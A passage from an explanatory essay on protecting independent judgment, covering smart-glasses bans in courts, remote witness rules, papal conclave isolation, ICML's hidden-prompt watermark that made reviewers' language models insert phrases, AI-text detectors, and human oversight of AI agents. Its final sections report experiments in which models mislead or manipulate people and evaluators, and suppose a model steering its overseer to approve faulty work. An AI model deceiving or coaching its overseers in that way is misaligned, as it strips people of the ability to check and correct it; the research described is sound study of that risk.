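Courts have also begun to ban smart glasses. The New York State court system banned them in July 2026 for everyone, including lawyers and witnesses. Court officers keep the glasses during the visit, and anyone who needs prescription lenses has to bring an ordinary pair, according to the New York State Bar Association's *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings*. Courts in England and Wales now confiscate Meta's glasses at the entrance and return them when the owner leaves.

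Both bans are meant to prevent secret recording. They would have stopped Jakstys from wearing the glasses, but might not have stopped the call. Visitors to English courts may still bring in smartphones, as Winson points out in *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals*, and a phone can connect to other devices that a person wears. A narrower rule, under which witnesses hand over their phones just before giving evidence and collect them afterwards, would do more to prevent outside help. It would inconvenience a handful of people a day in each courtroom, and only while they testified.

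### Witnesses who testify by video

Jakstys was in the same room as the judge, and people near him heard the interference within a few questions. When a witness testifies from home or an office, nobody from the court may be close enough to hear anything. The problem became pressing in 2020, when the pandemic moved many hearings online. Much of the guidance comes from arbitration, where the parties take a dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court.

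The strictest option is to send an invigilator to the room where a remote witness testifies. Under the rules of an arbitration centre in Abu Dhabi, the invigilator may inspect the room for unauthorised materials and equipment, and stay during the testimony. If no invigilator can attend, the witness must be alone, and a camera must show both the witness and a reasonably complete view of the room. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ADGMAC Protocol for Remote Hearings* (2021), witnesses must also confirm at the start who else is present.

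The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers many large international arbitrations, leaves more to the parties. Its *Checklist for a Protocol on Virtual Hearings* (2026) asks them to agree whether they need a 360-degree view of every room. Earlier ICC guidance (2025) mentions a second camera or mirrors as alternatives, if the tribunal requires them. It also advises a practice session with the witness in the place and on the equipment to be used at the hearing. The session is mainly meant to avoid technical trouble, but it also gives the organisers a first look at the room.

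Law360's *Some Needed Guidance For Remote Arbitration* describes a cheaper method, in which someone pans the camera around the room at random moments. If a helper is in the room for a quarter of the testimony, five random pans have about a three in four chance of catching him (1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76), provided he can't hide when the camera starts to move. Neither panning nor a 360-degree camera will reveal a voice in the witness's ear. The witness also has a good reason to look at the computer screen, where a message could appear. Some tribunals therefore disable the chat function, or send the witness a laptop with chat already disabled. Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Arbitration Hearings Prompt Witness Coaching Fears* also mentions hearing centres, where staff can watch the witness in person.

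Declarations are easy to require. In the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Videohearing Sample Witness Instructions* (2020), witnesses agree to answer without help or coaching "from anyone or anything, including your own notes". They confirm that they are alone or say who is with them, put their devices aside and close all other programs. A declaration can't detect a helper, and a witness who is ready to lie under oath will presumably lie about this too. But it makes the rule clear to honest witnesses, some of whom might otherwise see no harm in looking at their notes. The wording "anyone or anything", written two years before ChatGPT, also covers help from an AI model.

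### How the Vatican isolates the cardinals

A conclave is the meeting at which cardinals under 80 elect a pope. *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) sets the current rules, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) amended them. John Paul II banned any device that can record or transmit, both to protect secrecy and to guard the cardinals against "possible threats to their independence of judgment and freedom of decision".

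Outsiders have tried to influence papal elections openly as well as in secret. In 1903 a cardinal from Kraków read out the Austrian emperor's veto of a leading candidate. Electors now swear never to support an attempt by a government, group or individual to intervene in the vote.

The cardinals vote in the Sistine Chapel and sleep at the Santa Marta residence, both inside Vatican City. Nobody may approach them on the way between the two, and anyone who meets one by chance may not talk to him. The cardinals may not telephone, write to outsiders, read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. A small group of cardinals can allow an exception for a grave and urgent reason. Technicians search the chapel and the areas around it for hidden equipment. In 2025 they also searched the residence, according to the Italian bishops' news agency SIR.

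The cardinals are isolated only during the election, so they can enter it well informed. In the two weeks or more between a pope's death and the conclave, they meet daily to discuss the state of the Church and can consult anyone they like. During the conclave, they may still persuade one another.

#### Staff and their oath

The cardinals need other people to cook, clean and treat the sick, and these helpers have to go in and out of the closed area. The Journal reported that there were 70 to 80 of them in 2025. They include doctors, confessors and masters of ceremonies, and the cardinals in charge have to approve them beforehand. Before the election, all these helpers swear to keep the voting secret for ever and not to use recording equipment. In 2025 they took this oath on 5 May, two days before the first vote (Exaudi).

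Staff who reveal the voting are automatically excommunicated, which bars them from the sacraments. The 1996 rules already contained this penalty, although the oath mentioned only penalties that the next pope would choose. In 2013 Benedict XVI added excommunication to the oath and also made it the penalty for planting recording or transmitting equipment. The old rule on equipment applied if an offence should "occur and be discovered", and he removed "and be discovered". For a believer, an automatic penalty takes effect even if nobody finds out. Few other organisations can threaten such a penalty, and it has no force for non-believers.

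#### A phone in the chapel

Reports disagree about whether the cardinals gave up their phones for the May 2025 conclave. *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity*, a news report from the first day, says they did. According to Ara's *Digits and Andromynas*, the Vatican's spokesman said that the cardinals had been invited to leave their devices in their rooms, and that officials would trust them and not search anyone. The Vatican installed jammers in both the chapel and the residence. USCCB's *Creation, Last Judgment, stoves* reports that it had also used jammers in 2013. Italian media reported that the phone signal throughout the Vatican went off an hour and a half before the cardinals walked to the chapel.

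A phone still got into the conclave that elected Pope Leo. McElwee (2026), in *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo*, relays the account from a book by Vatican correspondents Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué. As the cardinals were preparing for their first vote, security officials detected an active mobile connection. One of the older cardinals then found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. The book says he was distressed and does not suggest that he had kept it on purpose.

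Trust failed here because someone forgot, which an oath cannot prevent. A search at the door would probably have found the phone. If the connection was active, the jamming was either incomplete or not yet on. The detector worked because no phone in that room was supposed to be transmitting, so a single signal was enough to raise the alarm. Korea's exam halls lacked that advantage because they were surrounded by homes, where phones could be transmitting legitimately.

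#### Why the Vatican can afford it

In 2025, 133 cardinals elected Leo XIV on the fourth ballot, on the second day of the conclave. Counting their staff, the isolation came to a little over 400 person-days. The conclaves of 2005 and 2013 also ended on the second day. The Vatican owns the buildings, governs the territory around them and can switch off its own phone signal. The cardinals arrange their other work in advance, and the next election is usually years away. An organisation that needed independent decisions every working day would have to maintain these conditions continually, and would soon struggle to find people willing to live that way.

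Outsiders can't measure how well the isolation works. Nobody can say which candidate was the right choice, so there is no score to compare with an expected one, and officials burn the ballots. If a cardinal had secretly received advice, outsiders couldn't tell from the result. The phone shows that at least one device got past the first precautions, but not whether there were others that never transmitted.

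The oath of secrecy has failed in part. Cardinals may not reveal the voting without the pope's permission, yet O'Connell and Piqué obtained figures from interviews with clerics who took part, including the 108 votes that elected Leo. Some of the men who swore the oath evidently decide for themselves which parts of it to keep, but this doesn't show that anyone broke the promise to resist outside interference. Talking to a journalist months later cannot change the vote, and a cardinal may think it much less serious than accepting interference.

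## Conference reviewers caught using language models in secret

Nobody can isolate scientific reviewers the way the Vatican isolates cardinals, because there are thousands of them and they work from home for weeks. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chooses which papers to publish through peer review, in which researchers judge one another's work. In computer science, a place at such a conference can count for as much as an article in a leading journal. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. In March 2026 the organisers announced that 506 of their 17,886 reviewers had used language models after agreeing not to.

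### Two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its programme chairs surveyed past reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Only 74 people replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing models, a wide enough split that the chairs offered both policies.

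The conservative policy barred reviewers from using a language model at any stage. The permissive policy let them ask a model to explain the paper, look for related work and polish their own text, but not to list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. ICML advised them to form their judgement without the model and return to it only for wording.

Authors could require the ban for their own papers, and they did so for 29% of papers in the main track. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked in advance, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half would accept either. Each reviewer then got one policy for all the papers they reviewed. The chairs say they did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

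This makes a violation harder to excuse, because a reviewer who thought a ban unrealistic could have asked for the other policy, and authors who wanted a human review could not check whether they got one. ICML also required reviewers whose own papers were under the ban to be willing to follow it, so that nobody could demand human reviewers and then use a model on other people's work. This rule gave some reviewers less choice, because they had to accept the ban if their co-authors insisted on it.

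### How the trap worked

A hidden watermark is text that people do not see but a language model reads, placed in a document so that the model's output reveals that a model was used. ICML's organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an invisible instruction to the paper's PDF, telling any model that read it to include both phrases in its review. Software then searched each finished review for that paper's two phrases.

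The organisers put the watermark in the paper and checked for it in the text of the review, so they didn't need to watch anyone or know which model a reviewer had used.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. A person checked every match, because a reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and quoted it as a warning.

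#### The odds of a false match

The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, different pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. Reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under the ban. If each happened to contain exactly one pair of dictionary phrases, the chance of at least one false match would be at most 53,000 divided by 14.4 billion, or about one in 270,000.

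Ordinary reviews may contain more of the phrases than that. A review with *m* of them contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight phrases make 28 pairs. The chairs put the chance of even one false flag among all 53,000 reviews at one in 10,000. An average of 27 pairs per review would give about that chance.

#### Why the phrases have to be random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, one of the four researchers, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. They explain why organisers shouldn't simply look for expressions that are common in models' writing but rare in people's. If one reviewer in 1,000 naturally uses such an expression, the average rate of false accusations looks low, but that reviewer may use it in every review and be accused every time. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much text written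 by models.

A random draw avoids this because it doesn't depend on how anyone writes. In the simpler case where each paper gets one phrase, drawn from a dictionary of *N* phrases, an honest review that contains *k* of them has a *k/N* chance of containing the drawn phrase. A review containing every phrase would always match, so the test ignores reviews with too many of them.

With many reviews, the chance of at least one false flag is no more than the sum of the individual chances:

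*P(any false flag) ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / N*.

This holds even if the reviews are not independent, for instance because one person wrote several of them.

The usual way to limit the total chance of a false flag is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each review an equal share of the permitted error. Rao and colleagues show that this can make the test useless. One of their watermarks was a made-up citation, with 109,989 possible combinations of surname and year. They tried it on 10,022 real reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the organisers accept a 1% chance of any false flag, the test can flag a review only if the number of possible citations it contains is at most 0.01 × 109,989 / 10,022, or about 0.11. But a review must contain at least one to be flagged, so the test could never flag anybody.

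They solve this by pooling the allowance, so that all the reviews together may contain up to 0.01 × 109,989, or about 1,100, of the citations. The reviews contained about 320, because most had none. The organisers can therefore flag every match, and the chance of any false flag is still only about 0.3%. If the total is too high, the software discards the most common phrases, or the reviews with the most phrases, before it looks at which phrases the organisers drew.

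The journal version, *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, tests this on the 2021 reviews and on another 28,028 from 2024. The researchers added 100 generated reviews with the watermark to each set. With a 1% limit on the chance of any false flag, the test found all 100 and flagged no others. With a 0.1% limit, it still found 92. In separate tests, models included the citation in 98.6% of the reviews they wrote, and the citation usually survived when another model reworded the text. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so ICML's figure of over 80% is a better guide to how well the trap could work in 2026.

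### What it caught and what it missed

The watermark exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, or 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the pool and deleted their other reviews too.

Authors submitting a paper to ICML had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal" reviewer, in return for the reviews their paper would receive. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of submissions.

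Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. A match shows that a model processed the paper and generated some of the review's text, but the reviewer may still have formed their own opinion.

The chairs also said that the method may catch only the most careless violations, such as giving the PDF to a model and pasting its output into the review. A reviewer who reads a model's opinion and then writes the review in their own words carries the advice in memory, like the chess player returning from the toilet. The watermark was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and the chairs admitted that it is not difficult to get around. Many of the 506 were therefore probably in a hurry and had not planned a deception carefully.

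Kim and colleagues give two other measures of how many reviewers used models. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July, leaving out those already caught, and they ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Measure | What it counts | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark | Reviews with both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
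| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews not classified as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The ban covered about 11,000 reviewers. If those the watermark missed used models as often as the survey's respondents reported, about 2,400 more reviewers broke the ban, and the watermark caught roughly one violator in six. This estimate is crude because fewer than a tenth of reviewers answered the survey, and people with awards for good reviewing were overrepresented. Some respondents may also have falsely denied using a model, which could explain part of the gap between the survey's results and Pangram's, as could errors by Pangram.

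Most of this use was milder than what the watermark is designed to catch. Across both policies, 74% of the reviewers who used a model had it polish their text, and 67% used it to understand the paper. But among permissive-policy reviewers, 15% admitted asking a model for a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 36.5% admitted doing at least one thing their policy explicitly prohibited. Reviewers blamed their workload and said they weren't sure what was allowed. One admitted that a model had sometimes influenced them "to change the final judgment".

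### Whether the ban changed the decisions

The organisers also ran a randomised experiment. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy and moved a random tenth to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kim and colleagues also compared reviews of 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, and again the scores were practically the same. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 6% longer.

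The experiment could have missed harm from secret help, because it compared two rules and many reviewers broke the stricter one. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written among people randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% in the other group, so the policy changed only about 13 reviews in 100. The difference in average scores could plausibly be as large as 0.07 points in either direction. If it came entirely from those 13 reviews, each could have shifted by about half a point. Mistakes that favour some papers and hurt others can also cancel out in the average.

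However, human reviewers working alone set a modest standard. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an error planted in a paper. The case for the ban rests partly on what authors were promised. One respondent who had not used a model wanted the review to reflect "my own understanding and independent judgment".

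### Objections to the trap and the penalty

Some scientists objected to the hidden instructions, The Transmitter reports in *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The organisers had invisibly altered other people's papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the organisers also threatened to punish authors who hid instructions to models in their own papers.

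Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews, but that support doesn't settle whether the method was honest. A better defence is that ICML's hidden instruction tempted nobody, left the visible paper unchanged and had no effect on reviewers who kept their promise not to use a model. Authors typically hide instructions to win a better score, whereas ICML's only marked the text of the review.

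That defence is weaker for reviewers under the permissive policy. The same test flagged about 1,000 of their roughly 34,000 reviews (2.9%). ICML took no action against these reviewers. Some had presumably let a model do more than the policy allowed, but others may only have uploaded the paper and asked for help with their wording, which was allowed. In that case, the conference's own instruction put two irrelevant phrases into their reviews.

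The penalty also punished innocent co-authors. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if the 497 rejected papers were typical, around 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. A doctoral student could lose a publication because a senior colleague pasted in a language model's review of someone else's paper.

ICML had warned authors that they could lose all their papers over a reviewer's failure. The chairs justified this by saying that authors owe the community reviews in return for those they receive. The rule gives research groups a motive to nominate someone reliable, much as baseball's fines give clubs a motive to supervise their players. But a co-author normally can't see how a colleague writes confidential reviews, whereas a club can watch its own dugout. Some survey respondents suggested banning offenders from submitting for several years, which would punish the person who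 broke the rule more directly.

Another critic, quoted by Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* from a report in *Nature*, said the crackdown would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and drive them away from policies that ban models. If reviewers openly choose the permissive policy instead, authors at least know what to expect, but a conference might then have too few people willing to review papers whose authors want the ban. ICML's reciprocity rule partly prevents this shortage by requiring those authors to supply some of the reviewers.

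Several survey respondents praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many wanted conferences to provide an approved model that keeps a log. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, is trying something similar with volunteers in 2026. Its *AI reviewing experiment* records everything participants type into the model and everything it answers, with random codes in place of names. Such a log shows what the model contributed, but not whether a reviewer also consulted another model privately.

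### Disclosure and text detectors at ICLR

For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instead let reviewers use models, but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for everything they submitted. In November 2025, authors began to complain about reviews that looked generated. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one reviewer who had pasted in a model's answer without removing its introductory remarks.

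ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could examine all of them. The developers of Pangram, an AI-text detector, ran it on about 75,800 reviews and estimated that 21%, about 16,000, were fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives workload as one likely cause, since each reviewer had two weeks to review five papers.

ICLR used detectors only to select reviews for closer attention, as Regan's screening test does in chess. The area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, then looked for concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers responsible for very poor reviews could lose their own submissions. ICLR therefore didn't have to prove who wrote the text, because inventing a reference is misconduct whether or not a model did it. But this approach lets a competent generated review pass, even if the reviewer never disclosed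 the help.

#### How far to trust the detectors

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models write new reviews of the same papers or polish the old ones. The two commercial detectors did best.

| Type of review | Pangram calls it generated | GPTZero calls it generated |
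|---|---|---|
| Entirely generated | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a person alone | 0% | 1% |

The last row may be too favourable, because the developers could have trained the detectors on those old reviews. The middle row shows the main problem for a conference that permits polishing. If all 34,000 or so reviews under ICML's permissive policy were human-written but polished, Pangram would wrongly flag about 1,050 as generated. With the watermark, the expected number of false flags among 53,000 reviews was about 0.0001.

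Saha and colleagues warn that Pangram's 21% probably includes reviews in which a model played only a partial role. Light polishing can't account for much of that figure, because even if every ICLR reviewer had only polished, a 3.1% error rate would produce only about 3 of the 21 percentage points. A larger share may come from reviewers who had a model expand their own notes into full text, and it isn't obvious whether those reviews should count as generated.

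Another detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), classified far fewer reviews as fully generated than EditLens, the model behind Pangram's estimate. On the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, EditLens put the share at 24% and Sem-Detect at 5%. The two roughly agreed on the share of reviews that involved any model use, at 56% and 66%. The extent of model use is therefore much less uncertain than how much of the judging reviewers handed over.

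Authors' complaints offer some independent support for Pangram. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 58 ICLR reviews that authors had publicly called AI-generated, and Pangram had classified 50 of them as fully AI-generated. If its labels were random, it would have flagged about 12. However, authors complain mostly about the worst reviews, so this is little evidence of how often Pangram wrongly flags careful reviews that nobody suspects.

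A watermark match is strong enough evidence to support a case against an individual reviewer, and it requires no estimate of how that person normally writes. But organisers have to plant the watermark before reviewing starts, and they can't use it to measure how common secret use of language models is. They can run a detector on old reviews to get a rough total, but where the rules permit polishing with a language model, the detector's result alone is too weak to justify punishing anyone.

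### Paid workers

Unlike most conference reviewers, who are volunteers, crowd workers are paid to do small online tasks. This gives them an additional reason to use a model, because finishing faster raises their hourly pay. Companies also hire crowd workers to rate the answers of AI systems, so secret use of models by these workers matters for oversight too.

In experiments from 2023, published in a journal in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowd workers to summarise texts. They estimated that about 30% used a language model when the instructions did not mention it. Asking workers not to use one and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The task was writing rather than rating, and models have become far better and more widely used since, so the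 figure for raters today could be quite different.

Employees elsewhere also hide their use of AI. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people, in which about half of the employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half had concealed their use and presented AI output as their own work.

Veselovsky and colleagues also found that when they asked workers not to use a model, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. An employer who judges only the finished text may therefore reward workers who used one anyway.

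## How people who oversee AI differ from contestants

Conference reviewers can do their job without a language model, though many would prefer to use one. It is much harder for people who check AI systems at a leading company to work without one, because models produce more output than anyone can read unaided.

### Three oversight jobs

The most common overseer is an employee who approves what an AI agent has done or proposes to do. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judge the results and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested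 the repair and prompted an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. An engineer in that position may know little about the fault beyond Claude's account of it.

The Rundown AI also reports figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Running time is a crude measure of how much there is to check, but more than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

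The agents are useful, but their work needs checking. OpenAI estimates that in October they finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission requests from its coding tool, Claude Code. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. But someone who has approved forty requests in a row is likely to be less alert to one they should refuse.

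#### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have Anthropic's equipment, office space and internal tools, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

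Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing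 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, provides their devices and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

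#### Operators under Article 14

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields they cover. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

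The Article also requires the system's design to let overseers remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

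The wording concerns reliance on the high-risk system itself, so it doesn't cover a bank employee who pastes a loan application into a separate chatbot and adopts its opinion. The strictest part of Article 14 has a similar weakness. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, two people must normally confirm it separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm one false match in 100. If both ask the same model and follow its advice, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the rate could be as high as the model's own error rate.

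### What a ban on help would cost

Chess organisers ban all help because they want to measure the player's own skill. An engineer who reviews code is employed to find faults, and models help him do that, so his employer doesn't need to know how well he reviews code without tools.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model trained to criticise code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. If the contractors had been forbidden to use the model, they would have missed more real bugs.

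Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When the AI was better than the person, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, perhaps because people couldn't tell when to overrule it. As models improve, more oversight will involve an AI that is better at the task than the person overseeing it.

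### Tests in which a model tries to mislead

In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured whether a model could push people towards a wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Participants who didn't know the purpose of the test had to make a business decision in a fictional scenario, based on a large amount of material. They could question a model that the researchers had set up to steer them to the wrong choice. Afterwards they answered questions about whether the model had seemed suspicious.

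A more aggressive version of the model misled more people, but it also made them much more suspicious. Participants rarely chose wrongly with an ordinary helpful model. Warning people to watch for suspicious behaviour made the model less successful at misleading them. These results are reassuring about the models of 2024, but today's are far stronger. Participants also had to stay alert for only one session, whereas an engineer would have to stay suspicious for years.

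Later experiments with other designs found large effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some got a neutral assistant, and others got one with hidden instructions to promote a harmful option.

| Assistant | Shifted towards the harmful option, financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
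|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no noticeable difference, so the model could apparently manipulate people without it. The participants were discussing invented dilemmas and had little reason to check what it told them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave people more reason to check by paying them for correct quiz answers. A model arguing for wrong answers still lowered their scores, and it was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade.

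AI companies have begun to track this ability. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Transluce's review at OpenAI should give outsiders some idea of how good OpenAI's tests are.

#### Misleading without instructions

In all three experiments, the researchers had told the model to mislead. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied the usual method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

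Training the model to win approval made its answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for computer programs. The evaluators' task was similar to that of an engineer who has ten minutes to review an hour of an agent's work. The result also shows that training that rewards approval can make faults harder to see, even if the model has no plan to deceive its overseer.

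### How readily people accept wrong advice

A wrong suggestion can sway a person's judgment even without any attempt to persuade. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested how suspicious each mammogram looked, using a category from the standard scale. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms.

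| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so nobody could tell from those cases alone which radiologists were thinking for themselves. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still made mistakes more than half the time. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder, the table overstates the effect of the advice.

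Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half got sound advice from a model on six cases, and the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 24 points. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias is therefore sensible but unlikely to be enough.

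People also misjudge how strongly advice has influenced them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice shifted their answers toward whichever choice it recommended, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

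### No documented case so far

No public report appears to document a real case of a model secretly coaching its overseer into a wrong decision. The evidence that this could happen comes from experiments, most of which involved people who had no professional duty to catch the model out.

A related case outside oversight became public in April 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich had used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posed as ordinary users, some with invented life stories, and members didn't know they were arguing with a model until the researchers told the moderators. The case shows that people can talk to a hidden model for months without noticing, though not that a model would start such a deception by itself, since people set this one up and chose its purpose.

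The lack of known cases of overseers being secretly coached is weak evidence that there have been none. A cheating chess player might leave a phone in a toilet or tell an accomplice. An overseer misled by a model's summary has nothing to hide or confess, and if anyone discovers the mistake, it will look like an ordinary error.

### What contests can take for granted

#### A player who knows he is cheating

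Bans and lost titles can deter only people who know they are breaking a rule. Fear of losing his job may stop an engineer from secretly handing his review to a chatbot. But punishing him for being coached without knowing it would only make his colleagues reluctant to report their own mistakes.

People who oversee AI also have no opponent with a reason to watch them. Nigalidze's and Shevchenko's chess opponents stood to lose from any cheating, so they noticed when the two players left for the toilet. When an engineer approves a faulty change too quickly, the colleagues waiting for it are usually pleased.

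#### A helper who wants the player to win

Feller's accomplice had a strong reason to send him good moves, but a model that advises its overseer on its own work may repeat its mistakes in the advice. If the model has aims of its own, getting the work approved may also serve those aims better than answering honestly.

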